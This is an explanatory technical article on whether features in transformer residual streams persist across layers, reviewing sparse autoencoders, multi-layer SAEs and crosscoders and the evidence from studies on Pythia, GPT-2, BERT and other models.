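# Evidence that residual stream features persist across transformer layers

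## What does it mean for a feature to persist across layers?

Feature persistence is the extent to which information that a transformer represents at one layer is still present at later layers. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small, 96 in GPT-3). For each token, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Information that layer 3 adds might still be there unchanged at layer 10, or a layer in between might have removed it, moved it to another part of the vector, or obscured it by adding other information. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, have studied which of these happens, mostly with learned dictionaries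 of features, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as persisting.

### The residual stream as a running sum

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and the MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector they started from. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

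$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's embedding, and $h'_k$ is the stream in layer $k$ after attention and before the MLP. The formula omits layer normalisation, which gives each block a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard size, however large the stream itself has grown.

Every term enters the residual stream's sum with weight 1, so the architecture has no built-in decay. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) concludes that information, once added, stays in its part of the space unless another layer actively deletes it. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that carries all information passed between layers. Blocks read from it by multiplying it by a weight matrix and write to it by adding a vector.

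### Features, superposition and cosine similarity

A feature, in the sense used here, is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in this space. "The text is in French" might be one direction and "this token is part of a date" another. The stream is then approximately a weighted sum of directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on the token at hand. Barez and colleagues call this linear picture a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

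A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which is also unproven, models represent many more features than that by using nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some interference between features. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can also happen when features do not outnumber neurons.

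The standard measure of how far two directions agree is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine similarity of 0 and a variance of $1/d$, hence a typical spread of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. That comes to 0.036 for $d = 768$, the size of GPT-2 small, and 0.021 for $d = 2{,}304$, the size of Gemma 2 2B. A similarity of 0.3 is thus more than eight times the chance spread in GPT-2 small, yet it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. Two directions can be far more alike than chance and still be quite different.

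The $1/\sqrt{d}$ figure assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is not true of real models' activations. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for comparisons between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the stream. With 4,096 dimensions, a similarity of −0.1 is about 6 standard deviations from zero if directions are random. When they instead drew vectors independently from each layer's real outputs, a typical case of the effect they were studying was only about 3 standard deviations out. The figure also applies only to a single pair chosen in advance, so it understates how high the best match among thousands of candidates will score by chance.

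### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the feature directions beforehand, so researchers learn them from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

where $\sigma$ sets many entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and there are usually many times more latents than dimensions. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the latent's encoder direction, which detects it in the activations. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of learned directions is the dictionary.

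Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while holding most latents at zero. One way to get the zeros is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the latents' values to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The other common way, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each vector. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) used $k = 32$ in their main experiments, with 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. For Pythia-70m, their smallest model, that means keeping 32 of 32,768 latents for each vector.

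Both methods leave out features weaker than some cut-off. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and of unit length, the L1 loss is smallest when a feature of true strength $a$ gets the value $\max(0,\, a - \lambda/2)$, so features weaker than $\lambda/2$ get the value zero. Under TopK, the cut-off is the strength of the $k$-th strongest latent, which varies across tokens and layers.

The dictionary itself can also cause a latent to be inactive. Barez and colleagues describe "absorption", in which a latent for words that start with S stays at zero on "short" because a latent specific to that word has taken over part of its direction. If this happens in the dictionary for layer 8 but not in the one for layer 7, the S latent appears to stop at layer 7, even though the model still represents the property at layer 8.

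### Three senses of persistence

Persistence of direction means that the model represents a feature by nearly the same vector at different layers. The test is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Persistence on a token means that a feature present at one layer for a given token is still present at later layers for that token, and the test is to run text through the model and follow one token upwards. Persistence of meaning is about pairs of latents at different layers: it holds when both respond to the same kind of input, whatever their directions. (Whether a feature that is active on one word is still active three words further on in the text is a different matter.)

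A feature's information can persist even when its direction changes. Suppose that whenever feature direction $a$ is present, a block writes $-a + b$, with $b$ perpendicular to $a$ and equally long. Any later block whose weights pick out $b$ can still use the information for that token, but the cosine similarity between the old direction and the new one is zero. Gradual change of this kind is called drift. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) contrast two definitions of what makes a feature the same across layers. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues required the feature to keep its direction. With a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers all layers jointly and gives each latent its own decoder direction per layer, a feature counts as the same if it activates on the same data points.

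A direction can also be used throughout the network even if it is active at only a few layers for any given token. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on activations from all layers and found that a latent is active at several layers over many tokens, but often at only one layer for a single token.

Latents at different layers can have the same meaning but fire on different tokens. For example, a hypothetical latent for dates at layer 5 might fire on "July", while its partner at layer 12 fires on the comma after the date, because attention has collected the information there. A person reading the top examples for each would call both of them date latents, yet neither persists on a single token across those layers. A direction can also stay the same across layers while its meaning changes. Lawson and colleagues expect early layers to encode mainly the token itself and its position,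 and later layers to encode more of the surrounding context. A direction that represents the word "bank" in an early layer could therefore represent something about the whole sentence in a later one, and the cosine similarity would still be high.

### A fixed feature in a growing stream

A feature's direction can persist across layers without the feature persisting on a given token, even if no layer deletes it, because the residual stream generally gets longer with depth. Lawson and colleagues found this increase when they measured the stream's mean length at every layer over 10 million tokens. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the growth averages about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, which compounds to nearly a fivefold increase over 36 layers. In some models, the stream shortens over part of the depth. One proposed explanation for the growth is that layer normalisation gives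 each block only a rescaled stream, which makes it hard for the block to subtract an old vector exactly but easy to outweigh it by writing slightly larger new ones.

Suppose a feature adds 5 units along a fixed direction when the stream's length is 10. Its share of the squared length is 25/100, or 25%. Many layers later, no block has changed those 5 units, but the stream's length is now 50, so the share is 25/2,500, or 1%. The direction has persisted perfectly, but a dictionary that keeps only the largest latents may miss the feature. If 32 perpendicular latents divided the squared length equally, each would hold about 3%, three times this feature's share. An L1 penalty can have the same effect. When the stream is scaled to unit length, the feature's strength is 0.5 at the early layer and 0.1 at the later one, so a cut-off between those values removes it only at the later layer.

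The later blocks also receive the rescaled stream, so the feature is diluted for them just as it is for the dictionary. A block with large enough weights along the direction can still respond to the feature. An intermediate block could also add another 20 units and restore the share to 25%. So when a latent stops firing, the cause may be deletion, dilution or a quirk of the dictionary, and the latent's activations alone are not enough to tell which.

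### Reasons to expect persistence

The most basic reason features persist is that each block adds its output to the stream, so a feature stays unless part of some block's output cancels it. Models also seem to use this persistence. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of how layers communicate in two language models, traces features that early layers write into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read. This communication works only if the layers in between leave those features mostly unchanged.

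The activations themselves are also similar at adjacent layers. Lawson and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a token's stream vectors at adjacent layers in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Averaged over 10 million tokens, the vectors were relatively similar, and more so in the larger models. Before comparing the vectors, they subtracted each layer's mean, which matters because a large component shared by all tokens would raise the similarity without reflecting anything specific to the token. For newer models, *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 95% between successive late layers, and classes those layers as "idle" because they add so little.

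The architecture makes persistence easy but does not guarantee it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $q$ does not simply add $v$ to the stream at later layers, because every block after $q$ receives a different input and its output changes non-linearly. The later blocks may amplify $v$, leave it unchanged or largely cancel it, and only experiments can show which.

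### Why similar vectors do not show that features last

Cosine similarity is a single number that depends mostly on the largest components of the vectors, so it can stay high even when smaller features disappear. If a layer deletes a feature that holds 1% of the stream's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, the similarity between the vectors before and after is $\sqrt{0.99}$, about 0.995. If the layer deletes nine such features at once, the similarity is still $\sqrt{0.91}$, about 0.954, and the two layers would count as nearly identical by the 95% standard.

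Additions are just as hard to detect. If a layer writes a perpendicular update 30% as long as the stream, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after is still $1/\sqrt{1.09}$, about 0.958. As the stream grows, an update of a given size lowers the similarity less. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) attributes the high similarity among middle layers to inputs so large that each layer's transformation leaves them nearly unchanged. High similarity at depth may therefore reflect the length of the stream more than the persistence of its features.

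Low similarity also proves little about whether a feature persisted. In the earlier example, the stream grew from length 10 to length 50. If the original vector survived intact and everything added was perpendicular to it, the similarity between the early and late vectors would be only 10/50, or 0.2.

### Signs that layers delete

Elhage and colleagues already suspected that some content does not stay in the residual stream. Space in the stream is scarce because an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their output. They saw hints in the weights that some MLP neurons and attention heads do "memory management" by detecting a vector in the stream and writing its negative. For example, some neurons had input and output weights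 that pointed in nearly opposite directions.

Patrawala and colleagues have since measured something like this for whole layers. For about 100,000 tokens, they compared the total vector that each layer adds with the one the next layer adds. If layers only built on one another, the similarity should be zero or positive. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, it was negative, at about −0.2 on average and as low as −0.4, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. For two additions of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. The cancellation is uneven, because the next layer almost completely undoes what was added along one set of directions and reinforces what was added along a smaller set. They conclude that the stream at any layer holds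 short-lived proposals alongside persistent features.

This is good evidence that deletion is routine. The interventions strengthen it, since the next layer adjusts its correction when the strength of the previous layer's contribution changes. The effect also develops during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. However, it was absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models. GPT-2 small is a popular test case for dictionary methods, so persistence measured there may not carry over to other model families.

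*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds a compatible pattern with a related measure. The similarity is negative through much of the first half of the network, which the paper interprets as erasure of existing features. It changes sharply near the middle, and later layers strengthen what is already there. The pattern is similar across model sizes. But this measure also uses whole vectors, so it shows that layers write against existing content without identifying which features they remove.

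### Why the question matters

Much interpretability work aims to find circuits, which are graphs of features and their causal links that explain how a model arrives at an output. Lindsey and colleagues use a hypothetical circuit to show how persistence affects such a graph. In their example, features 1 and 2 are present by layer $L$. The MLP blocks of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, perhaps because feature 3 represents "1 and 2 together". All three features are still present at layer $L+4$.

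With a separate SAE at each layer, features 1 and 2 each appear five times and feature 3 appears three times, for 13 features in total. Of the arrows between them, ten only connect a feature to its own copy one layer up, and four describe how feature 3 is computed. With an ideal dictionary shared by all layers, the graph would have three features and two causal links. In a real model with dozens of layers and thousands of active latents, this difference in size could determine whether a person can read the graph.

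The shorter graph is justified only if the copies it merges are one feature. This requires persistence on a token and persistence of meaning, but not persistence of direction, because a crosscoder can give the same latent a different direction at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the shortened causal story probably differs from what the underlying model does. If layers keep removing a feature and writing it again, the ten seemingly redundant arrows in the 13-feature graph represent real computation that the three-feature graph leaves out.

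## Does one dictionary trained on every layer find features active at many depths?

A simple way to look for directions that persist across layers is to train a single dictionary on activations from all layers. Each latent then has one direction, and if it is active at both layer 3 and layer 9, the residual stream has a component along that direction at both layers. A feature whose direction changes between layers needs a second latent, so this method counts it as two features.

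### An early attempt with BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted one dictionary across the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model that sees the text on both sides of each token. They reasoned that one set of directions should work for the whole network because each layer adds to the stream. Their method, sparse coding, has no encoder. Training alternates between two steps. The first keeps the directions fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The second keeps those strengths fixed and adjusts the directions.

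For each direction and layer, they computed an importance score, the average of the 1,000 largest strengths at that layer. Plotted against depth, the scores form fairly smooth curves. Directions for the meaning of a single word peak in the early layers and then decline slowly. Those that peak after layer 6 build up gradually and mostly respond to patterns in phrases and sentences. Yun and colleagues concluded that the model carries a strong early feature to the end, with decreasing weight as other features join it. Some decline is expected in BERT because it normalises the stream itself after every block, so each addition shrinks what was there before.

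The smooth curves suggest that a direction persists across layers, but they don't show whether it stays active on the same token. The score averages each layer's own top 1,000 tokens, which could be entirely different from one layer to the next. A direction that is active at only one layer for any given token could still have a smooth curve, as long as it is active on enough tokens at each depth.

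The same study shows that a direction's meaning can change while the direction stays fixed. At layer 0, one direction activates most strongly on the word "left" in several senses, including a political left wing and a left halfback in football. By layer 2 most of its top activations are on the verb, and by layer 4 all of them are. A classifier that uses only this direction's strength at layer 4 separates the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a BERT model fine-tuned for the task. At layer 10, 95.5% of another direction's top 200 activations are on measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "10 m (33 ft)". At layers 4 and 6 the figure is zero, because the direction responds to brackets and numbers in general. Other directions keep their meaning. African names make up 99% of one direction's top activations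 at layer 4 and all of them at layers 6, 8 and 10.

### The multi-layer sparse autoencoder

Lawson and colleagues used an SAE instead of sparse coding and took measurements on individual tokens. Their multi-layer SAE treats each layer's vector as a separate training example, and the encoder receives no label for the layer. They first tried concatenating the vectors from all layers, but gave this up because it produces only one set of latent values per token, so they couldn't plot the layers at which a latent is active.

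They trained these SAEs mainly on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using 1 billion tokens for each. Every token gives one vector per layer, so a 24-layer model yields 24 billion training examples. They also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using about 2.5 billion tokens for Gemma because training progressed more slowly. To keep the longer vectors in later layers from dominating training, they standardised every vector and minimised the fraction of variance the reconstruction left unexplained.

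A shared dictionary is only informative if it describes each layer about as well as a dictionary trained on that layer alone. For the three smallest Pythia models, Lawson and colleagues trained single-layer SAEs with the same settings and found that the multi-layer SAE performed comparably at each layer. They left out the last layer because its activations represent only the next-token prediction. The Pythia results deserve the most trust, given how accurately the multi-layer SAE reconstructed each model's activations. The unexplained variance was 8% to 11% for the Pythia models and 9% for GPT-2 small, but 21% for Gemma and 30% for Llama. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma.

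### Measuring how far a latent spreads

For a given latent $j$ and token $t$, Lawson and colleagues turned the latent's activations into a probability distribution over layers:

$$P(L=\ell \mid T=t, J=j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

Here $x_{t,\ell}$ is the stream vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_j$ is the value of latent $j$ on that vector. A latent with a value of 6 at layer 4, 2 at layer 5 and zero elsewhere gets probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for those two layers. The variance of the layer number is zero if the latent fires at only one layer and grows as the activity spreads out.

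They then calculated the same variance for each latent over all the tokens on which it fires, and for all latents together. Two ratios compare these quantities. They did not give them short names, so "reuse ratio" and "single-token ratio" will serve:

$$\text{reuse ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad \text{single-token ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J,T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

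The reuse ratio is 0 if every latent is active at only one layer, and 1 if all latents have the same average layer. The single-token ratio is the share of a latent's spread across layers that occurs within a single token. The rest comes from the latent firing at different layers for different tokens.

An example shows why both the variance over all tokens and the variance on each token are necessary. Suppose a "switching" latent fires only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 8 on the other half. Its average layer is 5, and its variance over all tokens is 9, since every firing is three layers from the average. Its variance on any single token is 0, since it fires at only one layer. A "steady" latent fires equally at layers 2 to 8 on every token. Its variance is $(9+4+1+0+1+4+9)/7 = 4$, both overall and on each token.

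The single-token ratio is 0 for a dictionary made only of switching latents and 1 for one made only of steady latents. The reuse ratio is higher for the switching latents, although they never stay active from one layer to the next. In a 12-layer model with equal total activity at every layer, the variance for the whole dictionary is about 11.9. The switching latent's variance is 76% of that, and the steady latent's is 34%.

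### Many layers overall, few on one token

Over 10 million tokens, Lawson and colleagues found reuse ratios between 54% and 88%, generally higher for larger models, so the same directions are used at many depths. The single-token ratio was only about 1% to 10%, so about 90% to 99% of a typical latent's spread comes from differences between tokens, as in the switching latent. Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on at a token and stay active at later layers.

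Heatmaps of the activity give the same impression. Most latents are active at several layers in the heatmaps that pool 10 million tokens, but at just one layer in those for the single prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". The heatmaps for GPT-2 small, Gemma and Llama look similar, except that Llama has more latents that fire only at the first layer.

According to the abstract, a latent's variance is about 100 times greater over many tokens than on one. That matches a single-token ratio of 1%, but at a ratio of 10% the difference is only tenfold.

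A ratio of 1% to 10% makes the spread across layers look smaller than it is, because variance grows with the square of the distance. A latent that is equally active at $n$ neighbouring layers has a variance of $(n^2-1)/12$. In a 12-layer model with equal activity at every layer and a reuse ratio of 70%, a single-token ratio of 1% corresponds to about 1.4 layers and a ratio of 10% to about 3.3. In a 24-layer model, the same ratios correspond to about 2.2 and 6.4 layers. These are only equivalents, since the same average could come from a few latents that span many layers and a majority that fire at only one. The single-prompt heatmaps suggest that kind of mixture, and "most latents fire at one layer" is a fair summary of them. But the variance ratio alone is also consistent with considerable persistence over short distances, especially in the deeper models.

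### Why latents switch off

One possible cause is that TopK keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each vector. A latent ranked 31st at layer 5 and 34th at layer 6 drops to zero even if its strength has hardly changed. Features also fall in the ranking as the growing residual stream dilutes them. When Lawson and colleagues compute the variance, they normalise the activations separately for each latent and token, so a latent that barely makes the top 32 at one layer counts as much as one that dominates the vector.

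If competition matters, allowing more latents to be active at once should make each one stay active across more layers. Lawson and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 16 to 512. As $k$ increased, latents were active at more layers, up to a point, and their activity was more evenly distributed over depth. This fits the explanation, but both measures pool many tokens, so they do not show that latents stayed active across more layers on individual tokens. A more direct test would compare a latent's value before the TopK step at neighbouring layers.

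Another possible cause is that the dictionary contains several near-copies of a direction, each used at a different layer. A feature that persists could then appear as a series of short-lived latents. Lawson and colleagues checked for this by computing the cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions and comparing the results with two artificial sets of vectors. The first set was independent random vectors. To make the second, they took a smaller number of random vectors, copied each one as many times as the model has layers, and added noise to every copy. These copies have similarities of around 0.5 with each other, which produces a second peak in the distribution. The real dictionaries had no comparable peak. Their similarities were slightly higher than those of random vectors, but few pairs were very similar.

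For GPT-2 small, the average similarity between a latent and its closest neighbour in the dictionary was 0.26. It would be about 0.15 for 49,152 random directions in 768 dimensions, so the latents are more similar than random directions but far from being copies.

This makes near-identical duplicates an unlikely explanation, but the dictionary could still use different latents for the same feature at different depths if the feature's direction drifts. For example, if the direction turns by 75 degrees between layer 4 and layer 12, one latent might represent the feature early on and another later. The check would miss this pair because their similarity would be 0.26, no higher than that of typical neighbours.

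Lawson and colleagues regard drift as a significant obstacle, and they tested one form of it directly. A dictionary with fixed directions assumes that the model uses the same coordinate system at every layer. They relaxed this assumption with the tuned lens, a tool that learns a correction for each layer,

$$x' = x + W_\ell\, x + b_\ell$$

so that the model's final output step, applied to $x'$, gives predictions close to those the full model makes. The correction translates each layer's vectors into something like the coordinates of the last layer. They applied published lenses to the vectors before encoding them and reversed the correction after decoding. If the layers differed mainly by such a change of coordinates, the same latent should now stay active over more of them.

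That happened only to a modest extent. The single-token ratio rose and the single-prompt heatmaps were somewhat more spread out, but the reuse ratio fell to between 37% and 41%. Part of the rise in the single-token ratio may come from how it is calculated, because its denominator is a latent's variance over many tokens. If the reuse ratio falls from 60% to 40% and the total variance is unchanged, the single-token ratio increases by half even if latents don't stay active across more layers on any token.

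The fall in the reuse ratio is harder to explain. Some directions in the ordinary dictionary may have represented different things at different depths, and the correction may have separated them. The lens is a limited test of drift. It applies one linear correction to everything at a layer, so it cannot undo changes that affect only some features. It is also trained only to match the model's next-token predictions, so it may not align features that matter for anything else.

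The model might also remove the features. The cancellation between neighbouring layers in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 models would have this effect. But the measurements that revealed this cancellation showed none in GPT-2, whose heatmaps look much like those of the other models, so it is unlikely to be the main reason. Competition and feature-specific drift remain the most likely causes, and the multi-layer SAE cannot distinguish between them.

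### Do features spread further in larger models?

The reuse ratio broadly increases with model size. This would make sense if the stream changes less from layer to layer in larger models, as whole-vector comparisons suggest. Two other measures that Lawson and colleagues tried do not fully support the trend.

Two measures of how widely a latent's activity is spread across layers don't depend on how far apart the layers are. One is the share of layers at which the latent is active on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens. The other is entropy, which is zero if all of the latent's activity is at one layer and highest if it is equal at every layer. Variance does depend on the distance between layers. A latent that is equally active at layers 0 and 5 has a variance of 6.25, while one that is equally active at layers 2, 3 and 4 has a variance of only 0.67, even though it is active at more layers.

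| Measure, over many tokens | In larger Pythia models | With more latents per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse ratio | Broadly higher | Higher |
| Entropy, relative to its maximum | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Share of layers at which a latent is active | Lower, or no clear trend | Lower |

Lawson and colleagues say in one passage that the share of active layers decreases with model size, and in another that it shows no clear trend. They also warn that the share depends strongly on the threshold. It is a poor guide to distance because it divides by the model's depth. A latent active at 3 of 6 layers scores 50%, while one active at 6 of 24 layers scores 25%.

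The results for dictionary size cast more doubt on the reuse ratio. With more latents, each one is active at fewer layers and its activity is less even, yet the reuse ratio goes up. This can happen if the layers where a latent is still active are further apart. Dictionary size also affects the comparison between models, because using 64 latents per dimension gives Pythia-70m 32,768 latents and Pythia-1.4b 131,072. Some of the apparent effect of model size could come from this difference in dictionary size. The evidence for wider reuse in larger models is suggestive at best, and it concerns directions over many tokens.

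### Dictionaries shared by some of the layers

Later shared dictionaries had a more practical aim, to avoid training an SAE for every layer. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) divided the layers of three Pythia models into groups of neighbours and trained one SAE per group. They grouped layers by the angle between their stream vectors, using the fewest groups for which the largest angle within a group, averaged over groups, stayed below 36 degrees (0.2 of 180 degrees).

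With this limit, each group contained one to four layers. Unexplained variance was only about 0.015 higher than with separate SAEs, and training took about half the compute. Beyond the limit, reconstruction worsened faster, and it was worst with a single SAE for all layers.

The poor result for the fully shared SAE may reflect less training as well as a lack of common directions, so it may not contradict the finding that a multi-layer SAE matches dedicated ones. Ghilardi and colleagues trained every SAE on 1 billion vectors, however many layers it covered. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, where they excluded the last layer, a single SAE for the other 11 saw about 91 million vectors from each. Lawson and colleagues trained theirs on 1 billion vectors per layer.

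Ghilardi and colleagues also mapped the layers at which each group SAE's latents were active over 1 million tokens. Most latents peaked at one layer and were also active in neighbouring layers. The spread was wider in early layers and in larger models. The difference between models gives some independent support for the size trend, though it comes from only three models of the same family. Because the maps pool tokens, they could look the same if each latent fired at only one layer per token and that layer varied slightly between tokens.

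Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, trained a small router to pick one layer for each token. The router adds up the token's vectors from layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, and computes a probability for each layer from the sum. The vector from the most probable layer, multiplied by that probability, then goes to a TopK SAE shared by all nine layers. Because the SAE reads each token at only one layer, it cannot show whether a latent would still be active at the next layer.

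Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how consistent the top examples of 100 latents were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The shared dictionary scored above 4.4, while an ordinary TopK SAE on layer 11 scored between about 3.7 and a little over 4. A control version without a learned router, which treated all nine layers equally, also scored higher than the ordinary SAE. These ratings suggest that latents in a shared dictionary can have clear meanings, but they do not establish that those meanings carry over from layer to layer, because a latent could score high by firing almost entirely at one of the nine layers.

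Averaged over tokens, the router gave more weight to the shallow and deep ends of its range than to the middle. Shi and colleagues connect this with Yun and colleagues' finding that word-level features peak in early layers and more abstract ones in late layers. Their examples, from Pythia-160m, are a latent for visual media terms that weakens with depth and one for expressions of time that strengthens. The router's preferences are only indirect evidence about features, because the router is trained for accurate reconstruction and may favour layers that are easy to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues write that the method is "not yet optimized for discovering cross-layer features". They tried feeding the SAE a weighted mixture of all nine layers, which might have captured such features, but saw no clear benefit.

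## Do crosscoder features span many layers, and do their directions stay fixed?

If a dictionary has one direction per latent, the latent switches off whether a feature changes direction or ends, so the two cases look the same. A crosscoder can distinguish them because each latent has a separate decoder direction at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in an October 2024 note from Anthropic. They found that many latents span much of the network and that most change direction substantially across layers. They ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting, but it is the main evidence on both points. A survey by Barez and colleagues cites only this note on how crosscoder features persist across layers.

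### How an acausal crosscoder works

For each token, the crosscoder takes the residual stream vectors $h_1, \dots, h_L$ from all $L$ layers. Each layer has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds up the results and then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{enc}^{\ell}\, h_\ell + b_{enc}\right)$$

Each latent therefore has one activation per token, not one per layer. Suppose layers 3, 4 and 5 contribute 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3 to a latent, the other layers contribute nothing, and the bias is −0.5. The activation is 1.3, and the crosscoder uses that number at every layer.

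To get back to the individual layers, it multiplies the same activations by a different decoder matrix for each one:

$$\hat{h}_\ell = W_{dec}^{\ell}\, z + b_{dec}^{\ell}$$

If a crosscoder latent has an activation of 1.3, and its decoder vector has length 1 at layer 4 and 0.5 at layer 5, it adds a vector of length 1.3 to the reconstruction of layer 4 and a vector of length 0.65 to the reconstruction of layer 5. Each vector can point in any direction. This crosscoder design is called acausal because information from the last layer can affect the reconstruction of the first, although nothing flows backwards through the layers of the model being studied.

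Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. With $w_i^\ell$ for the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert w_i^\ell \rVert_2$$

Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations separately before training, so that the long vectors of later layers would not dominate the error.

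### Why a latent can drop layers

The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its decoder norms across layers, so every layer where the latent has a nonzero decoder vector adds to the penalty. If a feature's direction is perpendicular to all others, the cut-off is $\lambda/2$, as in an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty, but it applies to each layer separately. The decoder vector can therefore shrink to exactly zero at layers where the feature is weak and stay long at the others.

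Lindsey and colleagues also considered penalising the length of a latent's decoder vectors joined into one long vector, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert w_i^\ell\rVert^2}$. In the same simple case, this would shrink the contributions at all layers by a common factor, so either all of them would remain or all would become zero. With $\lambda = 2$, a feature of strength 4 at one layer and 0.5 at another gets contributions of 3 and 0 under the sum, but about 3.0 and 0.38 under the square root. The square-root version gives more accurate reconstructions for the same number of active latents. They say it may be preferable when layer-specific features and comparisons with single-layer SAEs are both unimportant, but they used the sum in all their experiments.

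Summing decoder lengths across layers makes the results more useful as evidence of persistence. Under the sum, a latent with equal decoder lengths at 18 layers is penalized 18 times as much as a latent that writes at only one, the same as 18 separate SAE latents would be. Under the square root of the summed squares, it would be penalized only 4.2 times as much. Because the sum doesn't favor latents that span many layers, the penalty doesn't explain why they appear. However, the crosscoder's limited number of latents still favors merging features across layers.

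### What counts as the same feature

A crosscoder identifies a feature by the inputs on which it is active, not by its direction, so it can merge features that a person would consider distinct. For example, an early layer might represent that a word is the name of a month, and a later layer might use this to represent that a number is likely to come next. If the two always occur together, one latent can represent both, with a different decoder direction for each. The latent then spans many layers even though its meaning changes.

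A crosscoder latent has one activation per token, which is multiplied by a fixed vector for each layer, so its contributions at different layers must also stay in the same proportion on every token. In a multi-layer SAE, a latent can fire only at layer 2 on some tokens and only at layer 8 on others. A crosscoder would need two latents to represent this, or one latent that writes to both layers whenever it fires and adds an error at one of them.

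A crosscoder therefore cannot show at which layer a feature appears on a given token. If a feature is usually present from layer 4 but on some tokens only from layer 9, the decoder lengths reflect a kind of average, and the differences between tokens become part of the reconstruction error. A wide latent is evidence that activity at several layers tends to occur together, but the model may not represent the feature at all of those layers on every token.

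### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

To test whether layers share features in this sense, Lindsey and colleagues trained one acausal crosscoder on all layers of an unnamed 18-layer model. For comparison, they trained 18 SAEs, one per layer, with the same sparsity coefficient. For each compute budget, they searched for the best number of latents and training steps.

Training a crosscoder with $F$ latents takes about as much compute as training 18 SAEs with $F$ latents each, because both have an encoder and a decoder vector for every latent at every layer. But the SAEs have $18F$ latents in total, and a crosscoder with that many latents would take 18 times as much compute as the SAEs.

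With the total number of latents held equal, the crosscoder had a substantially better loss than the 18 SAEs. A crosscoder should do at least as well, because a set of 18 SAEs is equivalent to a crosscoder in which each latent reads and writes at a single layer. But it would have had no advantage if every layer had its own features, unrelated to those of other layers. It does better because it uses one latent where the SAEs need several, which frees the remaining latents for features that the SAEs leave out. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the structure in different layers is redundant, in the sense that it is linearly correlated.

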